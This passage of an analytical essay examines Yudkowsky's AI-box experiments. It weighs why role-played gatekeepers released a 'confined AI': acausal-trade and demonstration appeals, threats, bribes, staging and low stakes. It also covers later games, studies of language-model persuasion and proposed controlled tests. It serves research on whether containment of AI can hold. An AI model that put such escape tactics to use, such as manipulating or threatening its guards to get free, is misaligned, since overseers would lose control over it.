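JGWeissman suggested a way to make a similar appeal without breaking character. The AI tells its guard that, in the early days of AI research, people probably tested boxing by having one person play an AI and another play a gatekeeper. That gatekeeper would have reasoned much as the guard is reasoning now. If the guard decides to release the AI, it is therefore more likely that the gatekeeper did too, and that people took the result seriously as a warning and went on to build a friendly AI.

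The argument treats the two decisions as linked, like the answers of two identical calculators, so each person should choose as if he were choosing for both. Some decision theorists accept this kind of reasoning, even though the guard's decision cannot change the past. The player hearing the argument would also notice that he is the gatekeeper in an early test, which brings the real-world appeal back into the story.

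Ata agreed that this version seemed to be within the rules but did not find it very convincing, and expected that a gatekeeper who knew the relevant decision theory could find flaws in it. One flaw is that the guard would risk a catastrophe in his own world to improve the odds in others. He already faces a powerful AI that nobody has proved friendly, so the early tests evidently did not have the desired effect in his world. JGWeissman himself thought the argument looked like a way around the ban on breaking character, and more like a "super-clever special trick" than the hard way.

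The guess that Yudkowsky appealed to acausal trade, in which agents cooperate by predicting each other, relies on the same idea of linked choices. LessWrong's reference page *acausal trade* traces the concept to the debate over the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both betray than if they both cooperate.

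In the AI-box game, Yudkowsky might have argued that an AI would reward a guard for releasing it because it had predicted that he would release it only in return for a reward. Arepo suggested a similar argument, in which the confined AI threatens or bribes the gatekeeper with what future AIs will do. Unlike a threat inside the story, this could worry the real gatekeeper, because powerful AIs may exist one day. It would also come close to breaking the protocol, which forbids the AI player from getting somebody else to pay the gatekeeper.

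Such a trade requires the guard's choice to depend on what the AI will do once it is free. A human guard cannot predict that well enough. An AI that intends to keep its promise and one that intends to break it can send him the same messages, so he would release both or neither. The dishonest AI therefore gains nothing by keeping its word, and the guard has no good reason to expect a reward. A gatekeeper could miss this after hours of argument, but he would first have to find an unfamiliar theory convincing enough to act on, and there is no direct evidence that Yudkowsky ever mentioned the theory in a game.

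## Payment, threats and staged results

The explanations so far all assume that an argument, discomfort or concern for the public good changed the gatekeeper's mind. Some readers suspected instead that a gatekeeper might have reported a release because somebody had paid him, threatened him or agreed the result with him beforehand. They raised these as possibilities that outsiders could not rule out, and none claimed to know what had happened.

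### Garret's secret payment

A Something Awful member quoted in *Shut up and do the impossible!* thought that either the tests were faked or Yudkowsky had "creepy mind-control powers". In the comments, Ron Garret argued at length that they were faked. He wrote "I defy the data", meaning that he found the result so unlikely that he would sooner doubt the report. The only evidence of a win was the gatekeeper's statement, and a gatekeeper who had conspired with Yudkowsky would say the same thing. Garret added that the history of pseudoscience is full of hoaxes, which is why scientists distrust experiments whose data stay secret.

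Garret then said that, as the AI player, he would tell the gatekeeper that they both knew the situation was fake and that he had just sent $500 through PayPal. He would send another $500 if the gatekeeper said he had let the AI out. The $1,000 total is a hundred times what Russell gave up by releasing Yudkowsky. Garret thought that "from a strictly Bayesian point of view" a deal like this was overwhelmingly the more probable explanation.

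Whether he was right depends on how likely Yudkowsky was to arrange a false report and how likely he was to win honestly. Suppose, with invented figures, that there was a 1% chance of a secret deal, and that a deal always produces a reported release. If an honest player would win only one game in a thousand, the chance of a deal given a reported release is about 91%, since 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) is about 0.91. That chance falls to about 5% if an honest player would win one game in five.

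Garret's conclusion therefore depends on his assumption that honest wins are extremely rare. Moss_Piglet, who had objected to excusing a faked result, did not share that assumption. He found Yudkowsky's account fairly plausible because smarter people have been talked into weirder things.

Another commenter objected that Yudkowsky had too much at stake to offer a bribe, because his career could end if the gatekeeper published the offer. Garret replied that this depended on the career and on how much risk Yudkowsky would take. He also thought that simply assuming Yudkowsky was honest would be the kind of bias the blog existed to correct.

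Garret was right that a good reputation does not prove honesty, but staging the results would have been very risky. Yudkowsky could have dismissed a pasted conversation as a forgery, but a payment record would have been harder to dismiss. He would also have had to make the offer to people who had publicly disagreed with him about boxing, without knowing whether they would accept. Asking a close friend would have been safer, but there is no evidence that Russell or McFadzean was one. Each further staged game would have needed another accomplice. In a later discussion, one commenter conceded that collusion might explain the first release but asked why anyone else would have joined in.

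Garret did not stay committed to the theory. In the same discussion he found Barta's guess about publicity compelling, and he then signed up to play an AI. While preparing, he assumed that he needed secrecy to succeed, and he came up with an approach that he thought might work but would fail once he explained it. He expected it to be difficult to carry out and "not just a 'trick'". He lost the game, but his preparation had given him an innocent reason for the secrecy he had earlier criticised.

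### Threats a confined AI could not make

Timwi objected in *About the AI-Box experiment* that a human playing the AI can harm people outside the game. The player might threaten to hire someone to kill the gatekeeper's family, or to tell the gatekeeper's friends and colleagues that the gatekeeper was a rapist. Timwi would rather lose a few dollars and post a short message than risk anything like that. He argued that a release shows only that Yudkowsky can get someone to post a message saying they let the AI out, which is "a much weaker claim" than the one in dispute.

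He was right that the two situations differ. Yudkowsky can still carry out his threat if a gatekeeper refuses him, but a confined AI stays confined if a guard refuses it, so its threat is empty unless the guard expects it to get out some other way or to find someone outside to act for it.

The idea that Yudkowsky made a real threat is much less plausible as an account of what happened. He would have had to commit a serious crime, under his own name and in writing, to win a bet of $10 or $20. Oscar_Cunningham expected that a player who had given in to a threat would eventually reveal it, after taking precautions against revenge. Shulman later worked at Yudkowsky's institute, which one would not expect of a victim.

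The two refusals are also evidence that Yudkowsky did not use threats. Anyone who believed his family was in danger would probably give up $5,000 as readily as $10, so a threat that worked on Russell should also have worked on Wallace and D. Alex. After resisting, Wallace publicly vouched for Yudkowsky's conduct, which he would have been unlikely to do if Yudkowsky had threatened him.

### Agreeing only to say that the AI is out

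A later comment on *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, a report of a game between two other people, combines and generalizes these suspicions. The commenter argued that, because of the secrecy rule, a gatekeeper's announcement that he let the AI out is rather weak evidence that he did. The commenter suggested that in every reported escape, the AI player may have persuaded the gatekeeper to pretend, either with a bribe or by convincing him that reporting an escape would do good.

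It is hard to say what it would mean to pretend to release the AI, because no AI exists and the gatekeeper releases the imaginary one by saying that he does. A paid gatekeeper who types the words looks the same as one who releases it honestly, and only his reason differs. Under Yudkowsky's ban on outside payments, a release that someone had bought would not count as a win, even if the gatekeeper typed every word willingly.

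The commenter also pointed out that a gatekeeper might accept a small bribe when the only consequence is that people hear he lost a game, but demand far more to release a dangerous AI. So even if real guards can also be corrupt, we could infer little from a bought result in the game about what it would take to corrupt them.

### The gatekeeper announces the release

Yudkowsky told Wiik in 2002 that an AI player cannot claim a win over an unwilling opponent, because the gatekeeper has to announce the release himself. The protocol recommends that the loser announce the result in either case, so the AI player would report a failure to get out. This is sensible, because people seldom invent their own defeats. The protocol also recommends that the players publish their agreement and the sum at stake beforehand, and that the gatekeeper add a digital signature to his message if he has one. But a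 signature only shows who sent the message, so a gatekeeper who was an accomplice could still sign a false report.

The announcement also has to come from a real person. Garret asked how anyone could know that Yudkowsky had not invented Wallace. Wallace replied, with a smiley, that he hadn't let the AI out. This is a fair point, since an invented gatekeeper would be more useful to Yudkowsky if he reported a release. Garret could have answered that an invented gatekeeper who kept the AI in but vouched for Yudkowsky's fairness would be useful too.

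Another commenter took the question more seriously and reasoned that to invent Russell and McFadzean, Yudkowsky would have had to establish both characters before the games and keep them going afterwards. The commenter thought it would be easier to forge the SL4 archive, perhaps by writing a whole discussion list years later. But the commenter found evidence of Russell from other sources in a five-minute search, and was tempted to telephone him.

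The suspicion that the gatekeepers were invented is the easiest to check, and it is very probably false. McFadzean had been posting to the Extropians list since 1996, and Shulman went on to a public career. The Extropians archive also holds Yudkowsky's announcement of both early games, so forging the SL4 archive alone would not have been enough. The remaining question is whether the three gatekeepers who reported releases did so honestly.

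### The rules against payment and threats

JGWeissman reminded Timwi that the rules forbid real-world considerations. Timwi replied that he could not be rationally convinced of anything about the conversation until he saw it. JGWeissman answered that Timwi was wrong to claim that threats were possible within the rules. If Timwi instead believed that the gatekeepers were Yudkowsky's confederates, JGWeissman said, he should have said so, because that is an accusation of breaking the rules.

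The distinction is correct, but it doesn't remove the suspicion, because a rule against bribery doesn't prove that nobody paid a bribe. For the two games that came before the written rules, the reply depends entirely on Yudkowsky's word that he followed those rules anyway and bribed nobody.

Another participant, XiXiDu, said this reliance on Yudkowsky's word was his main problem with the test. He listed other things people had to accept because "Eliezer has assured us", including that the Singularity Institute works to benefit humanity and that Yudkowsky is honest. Miller did not think Yudkowsky had used a cheap trick, but believed he would lie if he thought it would be good for the future. FAWS replied that Yudkowsky at least claims otherwise. Yudkowsky had argued that if people knew he would lie to save the world, nobody could trust him whenever the world was at stake.

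That is a good reason for someone in Yudkowsky's position to be honest, though a dishonest person could give the same reason. His denial is still useful evidence, because any accomplice could have exposed a false one, and he could instead have kept silent about bribery, as he did about nearly everything else.

A transcript would help less than Timwi hoped. TheOtherDave pointed out that the conversation might be faked too, and that a sufficiently suspicious person could be convinced only by watching a game. Still, faking hours of believable conversation in 2002 would have taken much more work than agreeing on a one-line announcement.

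### The two losses

The most common argument against staging is that Yudkowsky went on playing and lost. A commenter who said he had released the AI, and so is presumably Shulman, asked why Yudkowsky would have played his last two games if his wins came from collusion. He argued that Yudkowsky must have thought he could win, since he played for large sums, and that his losses showed he had no persuasive superpower. If the commenter was Shulman, he was also defending himself, but his argument relies on the results of the games rather than on his own honesty.

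Yudkowsky's losses in the games played for larger sums are a strong argument against the idea that he staged every game. If he had been fixing the results, he would not have lost by accident. The larger sums would not have prevented him from fixing those games, because he could have secretly returned the gatekeeper's money afterwards. He might have staged a few losses to make his record more believable, but then he would have wanted people to know about them, and he never added these games to his public page.

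The argument is much weaker against the idea that he staged only the first two games. If he did, he had never won an honest game before the later challenges, so we would expect him to lose. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a player with no special skill wins one game in twenty and a skilled player wins half of his games. The unskilled player would lose two games in a row about 90% of the time, and the skilled player 25% of the time. Taken alone, the losses would then favour early staging by more than three to one.

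Shulman's release of the AI, however, is evidence against early staging. With the same numbers, it is ten times more likely against a skilled player than an unskilled one, which shifts the overall odds to nearly three to one against early staging. But Shulman said he had been indifferent to the money, so an unskilled player may have had a better chance against him than against most people. If that chance was one in four, the odds return to almost two to one in favour of early staging. The later results therefore cannot settle whether the early games were honest.

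The results also fit an innocent explanation. If small stakes make gatekeepers easier to persuade, an honest player would tend to win the early, low-stakes games and lose the later ones. Staging the early games would have required two accomplices, but the difference in stakes could produce the same pattern without any.

Yudkowsky's decision to play the later games is better evidence of his honesty than their results are. The large sums make the decision look braver than it was, though, because he may have owed nothing if the gatekeepers held out. Even if he had known that his earlier wins were fake, he might have seen the offers as chances to make money without risking any.

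He would still have been risking his reputation, because the secrecy rule lets both players report the outcome, and any honest opponent could have announced that he had failed. He also had an excuse to decline, because the challengers did not meet his own conditions for playing. He later wrote that losing "wrecked me for that day and the day afterward", which suggests he had expected to win, although readers who already distrust him will discount this.

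### The lack of direct evidence

There is no direct evidence that Yudkowsky staged any of the five games. Nobody has produced a record of a payment, a threatening message or a confession, and no gatekeeper is known to have withdrawn his report.

This silence is stronger evidence against threats than against payments, because a victim has a reason to speak once he feels safe, while a paid accomplice would embarrass himself by confessing. It is also stronger evidence in Shulman's case, because he has discussed his game. He volunteered an account that made the victory look less impressive, which an accomplice who had helped to fake it would be unlikely to do. Russell and McFadzean have not left comparable accounts, so suspicion about their games is harder to answer.

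The commenter who suggested that gatekeepers might only be pretending also proposed a way to check, which the protocol allows. With both players' permission, a trusted third party would read the conversation and publish only a few facts, such as whether the AI player had offered a bribe or the gatekeeper had given in to spread the word about AI safety. This would spare the players from putting an intimate and possibly embarrassing conversation on the internet. The third party would catch an offer like Garret's, made during the game, but would miss a deal the players had made by phone the day before.

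## Later games and tests that could tell the explanations apart

Yudkowsky's five games do not separate the explanations because too many things changed at once. Other people have since played the game, and a few changed one of the suspected causes. Their results make some explanations less plausible as a full account, although these were not controlled experiments.

### Tuxedage's games for money

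*I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* (2013) reports two more games by Tuxedage, a LessWrong user who had lost his first game as the AI player that January. The title is slightly misleading because only his win against SoundLogic was a release. He won the other game as the gatekeeper, by refusing to release an AI played by Fjoelsvider.

SoundLogic could not imagine what kind of argument might work and wanted to play out of curiosity, which is close to the attitude Shulman described. Tuxedage's advice to future AI players suggests how he won. He recommended a prepared script, control of the pace and "emotional trickery", and he did not believe any easy method works on everybody.

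A commenter who is evidently SoundLogic later said that, after a fair bit of thought, releasing the AI no longer seemed right. The commenter described it as more like a phase that lasted quite a while than a momentary lapse. This fits emotional pressure better than the demonstration appeal, since someone who released the AI for the public good would probably still approve of the decision.

Another commenter had read the log and confirmed that the players followed the rules. If that commenter was independent, Tuxedage probably did not offer a bribe during the game. Tuxedage had written his own rules, which banned the gatekeeper from answering every message with "k" or doing other things during the game. These rules may have made SoundLogic easier to persuade than a gatekeeper who could avoid engaging.

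So many people then asked to play that Tuxedage raised his price and accepted the two highest bidders. He lost both games, as he reported later that year in *AI Box Experiment Update #3*.

The first was against Alexei, who had written that it was "not that hard to say no". Alexei paid $300 to play and would have paid another $750 if he had released the AI, with the winnings going to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Alexei had strong feelings about friendly AI, as Tuxedage knew, so losing the money to that institute may have hurt him less than losing it to a stranger.

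The result fits the stakes explanation, but it could have had other causes. Alexei had a week and a half to prepare, and he already knew Tuxedage. He also had to leave as soon as the agreed two and a half hours ended, and Tuxedage thought he would plausibly have won with more time.

The players had also changed the rules so that the gatekeeper, instead of the AI player, decided what was true in the story. They did this because Alexei realised beforehand that he might feel compelled to release an AI if the backstory described its makers as extraordinarily careful about safety. He came close to losing anyway, and afterwards he was convinced that he would have lost under the original rule. His opinion supports the idea that fictional proof of safety helps the AI player, but nobody tested it by playing him again.

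The second game, against an anonymous gatekeeper for the same sums, avoided two of these complications. Tuxedage again controlled the facts of the story, and the game lasted five hours. The gatekeeper still refused to release the AI, so a gatekeeper can hold out against Tuxedage even without the rule change or an early finish.

This gatekeeper mainly wanted to prove that winning was trivial, a kind of outside motive that Shulman thought Yudkowsky could not overcome. Tuxedage admitted that he had expected his opponents to care more about learning than about winning. But the gatekeeper credited his success to studying Tuxedage's earlier posts, which helped him recognise the main tactic just in time. He thought there was a large chance he would have given in without those hints. His preparation explains the refusal at least as well as the $750 does.

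Both gatekeepers were impressed. Alexei put Tuxedage's chance of winning against an average person at 80%, and the anonymous gatekeeper put it at 90%. Tuxedage wondered whether they were rationalising an expensive purchase. He gave his overall record as three wins and three losses, but this evidently includes games he played as gatekeeper. He won one of the four games he described playing as the AI.

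### Two releases without a bet

In 2015, two friends who regularly role-played together by text published the log of a game in which the gatekeeper released the AI. Apparently no money was at stake. The AI player did not belong to the LessWrong community and expected to lose. The gatekeeper put his chance of losing at 0% and wanted to test whether he could stick to his decision.

For most of the game, the gatekeeper tried to use up the time by asking questions. The AI player, speaking in character, eventually got him to discuss whether its confinement was cruel. He released it after two hours and 32 minutes because he had not checked the time. The deadline the players had set had passed two minutes earlier, so he, like McFadzean, could have stopped and won.

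The log is good evidence that an AI player can win through argument and emotional pressure inside the story. The players lost part of the log and reconstructed it from memory, but what survives contains no bribe and no appeal to the public value of a release. The gatekeeper also seems not to have been especially worried about AI. He gave general AI a 30% chance of arriving this century, and thought that even a real boxed AI would have a 25% chance of persuading him.

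However, the game replaces one selection effect with another. The players were friends used to acting out miserable characters for each other, and Yudkowsky had asked in 2002 for results of that kind to be labelled "role-playing". An acquaintance who reviewed the log accepted it as a win but had a reservation about the agreed backstory, in which competent staff had built the AI and completely trusted the gatekeeper's judgement. This may have made release seem safer.

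Publishing the log had roughly the effect that Yudkowsky feared. One reader wrote that he would never have done what the gatekeeper did if he were worried about an unfriendly AI. But he also found the log very convincing evidence that somebody would release a real one, so publishing it did not defeat the experiment's purpose.

A more recent game supports similar explanations. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a game between two people who lived together and typed to each other from separate rooms. They dropped the usual $20 stake because it was too small to matter to the gatekeeper, a well-paid software engineer, and the AI player, known as Ra, could not easily afford one large enough to matter. The gatekeeper gave in after about four hours.

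This gatekeeper had planned to admit that Ra was right, if necessary, and then refuse anyway. Most sceptics think this plan cannot fail. Its failure suggests that the main difficulty is continuing to want to refuse after hours of conversation. The gatekeeper expected to give in even sooner in a rematch, so Ra's method, unlike some of Tuxedage's, evidently did not depend on surprise.

The lack of a bet fits the stakes explanation, but Ra also knew the gatekeeper very well, and releasing the AI harmed no one the gatekeeper cared about. The gatekeeper thought the conversation would have gone differently without the expectation of privacy, because it included many things that neither housemates nor strangers usually post online. The demonstration appeal is a less likely explanation, because the gatekeeper already believed that boxing would fail against a superintelligence and said the post was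 not really meant to persuade anyone of this.

### Unreported refusals

Published accounts may overrepresent wins by the AI player, because these make a more surprising story than a gatekeeper saying "no" for two hours. A commenter on the housemates' game suspected this kind of publication bias. The commenter had "predictably" won as gatekeeper and apparently never written it up. Another recalled easily winning against a friend in about 2015.

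Selective reporting could make AI players seem to win far more often than they do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they win 5 games in 100, and that people report every win but only one loss in ten. Readers would then hear of 5 wins and about 9 or 10 losses, and conclude that the AI player wins about a third of the time.

Some AI players report their losses. *gatekeeper victory ai box reflection* describes a new strategy that failed against a gatekeeper called DaemonicSigil. *I played as AI in AI Box* describes 2 hours and 20 minutes of frustration against a gatekeeper who behaved like a bureaucracy, outlawing some suggestions and consulting imaginary colleagues about others. That AI player obtained hospital databases and live video from mobile phones, and got nanobots released into the atmosphere, but still lost because the gatekeeper never let the AI out.

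Nobody knows how many games went unreported, so the later results cannot show how often gatekeepers give in. Yudkowsky asked players to announce their games in advance to avoid this problem, but the housemates did not. The results are more useful as evidence of what is possible, and individual reports can still show how a player won.

### AI persuaders and people paid to be right

Researchers have recently run much larger experiments in which AI systems influence people who have money at stake. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz with two options per question. Some worked alone, while others chatted with either a human persuader, who also earned money for succeeding, or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model from 2024. For each question, the researchers randomly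 assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer.

| Quiz takers | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the wrong option |
|---|---|
| Working alone, with no persuader | 70.2% |
| With a paid human persuader | 62.4% |
| With Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55.1% |

Claude lowered its partners' scores by about 15 correct answers per 100 questions, twice as much as the human persuaders did. It misled people even when they had money at stake, though they agreed with its wrong answers less often as the quiz went on. The human persuaders' influence did not decline during the ten questions.

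The quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues is weaker evidence against the stakes explanation than it seems. It paid all the quiz takers, so it cannot show whether unpaid people would have been easier to mislead. Quiz takers also have to judge which answer will earn them money, while a gatekeeper already knows that saying "no" will protect his money.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) did vary the stakes. They asked people six difficult questions about details in films and let them decline to answer. Some could consult an AI whose advice was almost always wrong. In the paid groups, a correct answer earned $0.10, a wrong one cost $0.10, and declining cost nothing.

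In the first of these paid experiments, with 812 participants, the money made people more careful with the AI. They asked for its advice on an average of 4.93 of the six questions, down from 5.44, and their share of correct answers rose from 10% to 17%. But people with the same money at stake and no AI got 33% right. In a second experiment, the researchers reminded participants of the stakes before every question. Those with access to the AI declined to answer 8% of the time, up from 2% without stakes. Those with money at stake but no AI declined 41% of the time.

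If ten cents can make people slightly more cautious, thousands of dollars might well have affected Yudkowsky's later gatekeepers. But participants kept following bad advice even though they could have avoided a loss by declining. The comparison with the box game is loose, because the AI gave brief advice and was not trying to wear anyone down. Participants also weren't told to resist it, and most of them probably thought it was helping them.

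People may also change their opinion without giving up money for it. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) had an AI argue with participants about public policy. The AI changed more opinions than a set of written cards did and made people more willing to sign a petition, but it did not significantly affect whether they donated part of a $3 bonus to the cause. In an investment task, it did make people more willing to stake a bonus of about $1. Whether a gatekeeper who has lost the argument gives up his money may likewise depend on what the AI player has asked him to believe.

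### Five tests

Unlike the box games, these experiments have many participants and randomly assign them to the conditions being compared. To explain the releases, researchers could run the full game with many randomly assigned gatekeepers, keeping the same AI players throughout and changing one suspected cause at a time.

Before the game, half of the gatekeepers could give Finney's proposed interview in public and the other half in private. If both kinds of interview made releases rarer, stating their reasons probably made gatekeepers less willing to release the AI. If only the public interviews had that effect, the cause was more likely embarrassment.

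A third party should hold the money, and the organisers should set the sum at random after the gatekeeper has volunteered, so that large bets do not simply attract confident people. After the housemates' game, for example, two readers each offered to bet at least $10,000 against $1,000 that nobody could make them release an AI.

Another commenter suggested that friends could send the gatekeeper's stake to a charity he would rather not support. This would also prevent the AI player from secretly returning it. The holder should make clear that the gatekeeper gets the money back if he refuses to release the AI, since Shulman seemed to think that people protect money less once it is in escrow.

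**Gatekeepers with no ties to the field** A commenter on Tuxedage's win recalled a series of games in which the gatekeepers probably all came from outside LessWrong. One, a fundamentalist Christian, refused to discuss release past a certain point because she thought AI research was immoral, and all the others released the AI. The commenter also recalled that unfriendly AIs got out faster on average, which would be hard to explain by fictional proof of safety. If accurate, this account would be strong evidence against the selection explanation. But the commenter called the memory "extremely fallible" and allowed that the AI player might have made it all up, so a new series with randomly recruited gatekeepers would be much more valuable.

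**A referee could read the log in confidence.** Alexei did something close to this by reading the log of Tuxedage's game against the anonymous gatekeeper and confirming that no rules were broken. A referee with no connection to either player could answer more specific questions, such as whether the AI player relied mainly on the gatekeeper's sympathy. Unlike the other tests, this one could apply to Yudkowsky's games, if the logs survive and the players agree.

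A ban on out-of-character argument should apply only to the AI player. If the gatekeeper also had to stay in character, he would lose his best defence, and releases might become more common for that reason alone. A gatekeeper could still think of the demonstration appeal himself, so the referee should ask him privately afterwards why he gave in.

The table gives the most natural prediction of each explanation, compared with ordinary games in which some gatekeepers release the AI.

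| Explanation | Public interview | Large sum at risk | Outsiders as gatekeepers | Confidential referee | Ban on leaving character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion inside the game | Slightly fewer releases | Somewhat fewer releases | Releases continue | Finds argument and pressure in character | Little change |
| Gatekeepers already concerned about AI | Fewer, if it screens out the half-hearted | Little change | Far fewer releases | Finds arguments that rely on shared beliefs | Little change |
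| Low stakes | Fewer releases | Far fewer releases | Little change | Finds a gatekeeper with little will to resist | Little change |
| Demonstration appeal | Unclear, since publicity and embarrassment both grow | Little change among sincere believers | Far fewer releases | Finds the appeal | Far fewer releases |
| Payment, threats or staging | Little change | Fewer, if the money cannot be returned | Almost none, if recruitment is random | Finds an offer, a threat or a hollow conversation | Little change |

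Recruiting outsiders would be the most informative single change, because three of the explanations predict that releases would then become much rarer. It could not distinguish between those three, so the organisers would also need the referee. Putting a large sum at risk is the best test of the stakes explanation, but only if gatekeepers without a large sum at risk sometimes release the AI.

The main obstacle is the number of games needed. Even if gatekeepers released the AI in 60% of games with small stakes and 20% of games with large ones, researchers would need about 23 games of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Those 46 games would take at least 92 hours of conversation for a single comparison. Both Yudkowsky and Tuxedage found a handful of games so unpleasant that they wanted to stop.

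## Which explanations make the releases uninformative about AI

Nobody has run these tests, so we don't know why the releases happened. Under some explanations, we can learn almost nothing about AI from them. An observation's likelihood ratio is its probability if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The observation is evidence for the claim only if this ratio is greater than one, and a ratio of one means that it has no bearing on the claim.

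A LessWrong commenter who disliked the experiment gave the extreme example of replacing the gatekeeper and the AI player with a coin toss that decides whether the AI gets out. The AI would be equally likely to get out whether or not a real one could talk its way past a guard, so the ratio would be one. The commenter argued that people can object to the experiment's design without having any opinion on whether a powerful AI would be hard to box.

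### How other routes to a release weaken the evidence

To use invented numbers, somebody who hasn't yet heard of any games might think there is a 10% chance that a skilled human can talk a resolute gatekeeper into a release, and that if this is possible, it works half the time. A gatekeeper might also report a release for another reason, such as a bribe, a wish to publicise the risks of AI, or indifference to the result. We can call the chance of this *a*.

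If the claim is false, only the other routes can produce a reported release, so its probability is *a*. If the claim is true, the AI stays in only when persuasion fails and no other route succeeds, which has probability 0.5(1 − *a*). The likelihood ratio is therefore

[1 − 0.5(1 − *a*)] / *a*

A prior of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, and multiplying those odds by the ratio gives the new odds.

| Chance of a reported release by another route (*a*) | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the claim after one reported release |
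|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.5 | about 85% |
| 0.3 | 2.2 | about 19% |
| 0.9 | 1.06 | about 10.5% |

If other routes to a release are very rare, a single release is enough to convince a sceptic. If they would produce one in three games in ten, the same report leaves him sceptical, and at nine in ten it gives him hardly any reason to change his mind. Two people can therefore agree on everything known about Russell's game and still draw opposite conclusions from it because they disagree about *a*.

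Even if honest persuasion could not work, a sceptic can think a release fairly likely without favouring any one explanation. Suppose that in such a game there is a 5% chance of a staged result, a 10% chance that the demonstration appeal succeeds and a 20% chance that the gatekeeper gives in because he doesn't much care. If these chances are independent, at least one of the three produces a release about 32% of the time. Defenders of the experiment often answer the suspicions one at a time, and each answer may be good, but the remaining doubts still add up.

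The refusals are easier to interpret because each one halves the odds of the claim, whatever *a* is. A refusal has probability 0.5(1 − *a*) if the claim is true and 1 − *a* if it is false. With *a* at 0.3, three releases and two refusals raise the probability of the claim from 10% to about 22%, hardly more than one release alone would. If *a* is above about 0.46, the five games count slightly against the claim.

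This calculation overstates the evidence from the releases because it treats the games as independent. If Yudkowsky had beaten Russell by some means other than persuasion, he would probably have tried it on McFadzean too, so the second release adds less evidence than the first. The value of *a* was also probably higher in the games with small stakes.

Another LessWrong commenter defended the results as statistically significant. If gatekeepers give in only 1% of the time, the chance of three or more releases in five games is about 1 in 100,000. That is a good reason to reject the 1% figure for games like Yudkowsky's, but it doesn't explain why gatekeepers gave in more often. If other routes alone would produce a release in 30% of games, three or more releases in five would happen about 16% of the time.

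The same problem affects the argument that the releases should change people's minds because they were so unexpected. One commenter remembered hearing about the experiments before they took place and predicting with high confidence that nobody would let Yudkowsky out. But a surprising result supports every explanation that would have made it likely, and collusion would have made a release very likely.

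### Four claims that people draw from the releases

The example concerned only one claim, but people cite the releases in support of several, and the evidence for each differs. In the protocol, Yudkowsky separated the claim that a transhuman AI can take over a human mind from the gatekeeper's claim that he cannot imagine being persuaded. A release could discredit the gatekeeper's confidence without showing that anyone can take over a mind.

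People who discuss the releases usually have one of these four claims in mind:

- No one could ever persuade me to release the AI.
- A human can persuade a resolute guard.
- An AI far more capable than any human could persuade a resolute guard.
- Boxing is useless.

The table gives the bearing of the releases on each claim, supposing that one explanation accounts for all of them.

| Explanation | No one could ever persuade me | A human can persuade a resolute guard | A far more capable AI could | Boxing is useless |
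|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion inside the game | Refuted for any gatekeeper who had said it | Strong support, because this is what happened | Good support, if the AI persuades at least as well as Yudkowsky | Weak support, because a box need not depend on one guard |
| Gatekeepers already concerned about AI | Refuted for people with their beliefs | Some support, but only for guards like them | Some support, because a laboratory's guards may share those beliefs | Very weak support, because a laboratory could choose other guards |
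| Low stakes | Hardly tested, because the gatekeeper had little reason to hold out | Almost no support, because he was not resolute | Weak support, because a real guard would have more to fear | Almost no support, for the same reason |
| Demonstration appeal | Refuted as worded, because words changed his decision | Weak support, because he gave up a game and not a real post | Almost no support, because a real AI is not a harmless demonstration | Almost no support beyond the arguments he heard |
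| Payment, threats or staging | Not tested, because argument did not decide the result | No support | No support | No support |

The claim "no one could ever persuade me" is the easiest to refute, because one honest release refutes it for the person who made it, but refuting it may not achieve much. One critic asked what the experiment tested besides two people's ability to outwit each other under arbitrary rules. A defender gave much the same answer as Yudkowsky had, but conceded that the result would not interest anyone who had always thought an unpersuadable guard was a silly idea, or who thought developers could easily measure an AI's social skill or keep it from developing any.

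The claim about human persuasion concerns resolute gatekeepers. Shulman, by his own account, was not resolute, so his release is poor evidence for the claim even if the game was completely honest. McFadzean's release is better evidence, since he had been convinced that he would win. The housemates' game may be better still, because that gatekeeper had a plan for refusing even after losing the argument.

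Applying these results to AI assumes that a smarter mind would persuade at least as well as a human. Timwi questioned this assumption in *About the AI-Box experiment*, arguing that if "transhuman" just means smarter than a human, then humans are "transcats", yet no human could take over a cat's mind through a terminal designed for cats. Oscar_Cunningham answered that Yudkowsky had already shown he could persuade gatekeepers to release him, so an AI smarter than Yudkowsky almost certainly could too.

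The comparison with cats is a useful warning that intelligence alone does not give one mind control over another. It is a weak objection here because a guard, unlike a cat, understands language and can change his mind about a proposal. But Oscar_Cunningham's answer rests on the assumption that persuasion caused the releases. If Yudkowsky won through the demonstration appeal, he used a method that a smarter AI could not copy.

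The housemates' gatekeeper also argued that because AI players sometimes win, there is "at least weak evidence" that a superintelligence could win too. The gatekeeper admitted that the game has lower stakes but said a human player is easier to guard. A gatekeeper in the game has to hold out for two hours rather than indefinitely as a full-time job, and the AI player can't copy itself to another computer and isn't superintelligent. The argument seems about right for a game that an AI player won by persuasion.

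Some people believed, for reasons unrelated to the releases, that a powerful AI could escape. In the comments on *Shut up and do the impossible!*, David wrote that he believed this because there are so many possible AIs, not because of the experiment. Christiano had doubts about how Yudkowsky had won, but he still strongly suspected that a transhuman AI could escape by more unexpected means. He would not have been very surprised if an extremely sophisticated AI could escape through a text channel that nobody was reading. Another reader mentioned a once fairly common combination of video card and monitor that a virus could set on fire.

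If someone is already 90% sure that a far more capable AI could persuade a guard, a release with a likelihood ratio of 2 raises their confidence only to about 95%. The releases matter most to people who are undecided about AI but fairly sure that the gatekeepers were honest and determined, and there may not be many such people.

### From a persuaded guard to a useless box

A persuaded guard is far from enough to show that boxing is useless. A LessWrong commenter called the experiment "a bit of a strawman" for boxing in general, because anybody seriously trying to confine an AI would see unrestricted conversation with humans as an obvious weak point. Another thought a security-minded person would at least require several people to be present and a significant number of them to agree before any release. This commenter did not blame Yudkowsky, whose experiment tested a level of security that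 several people had proposed.

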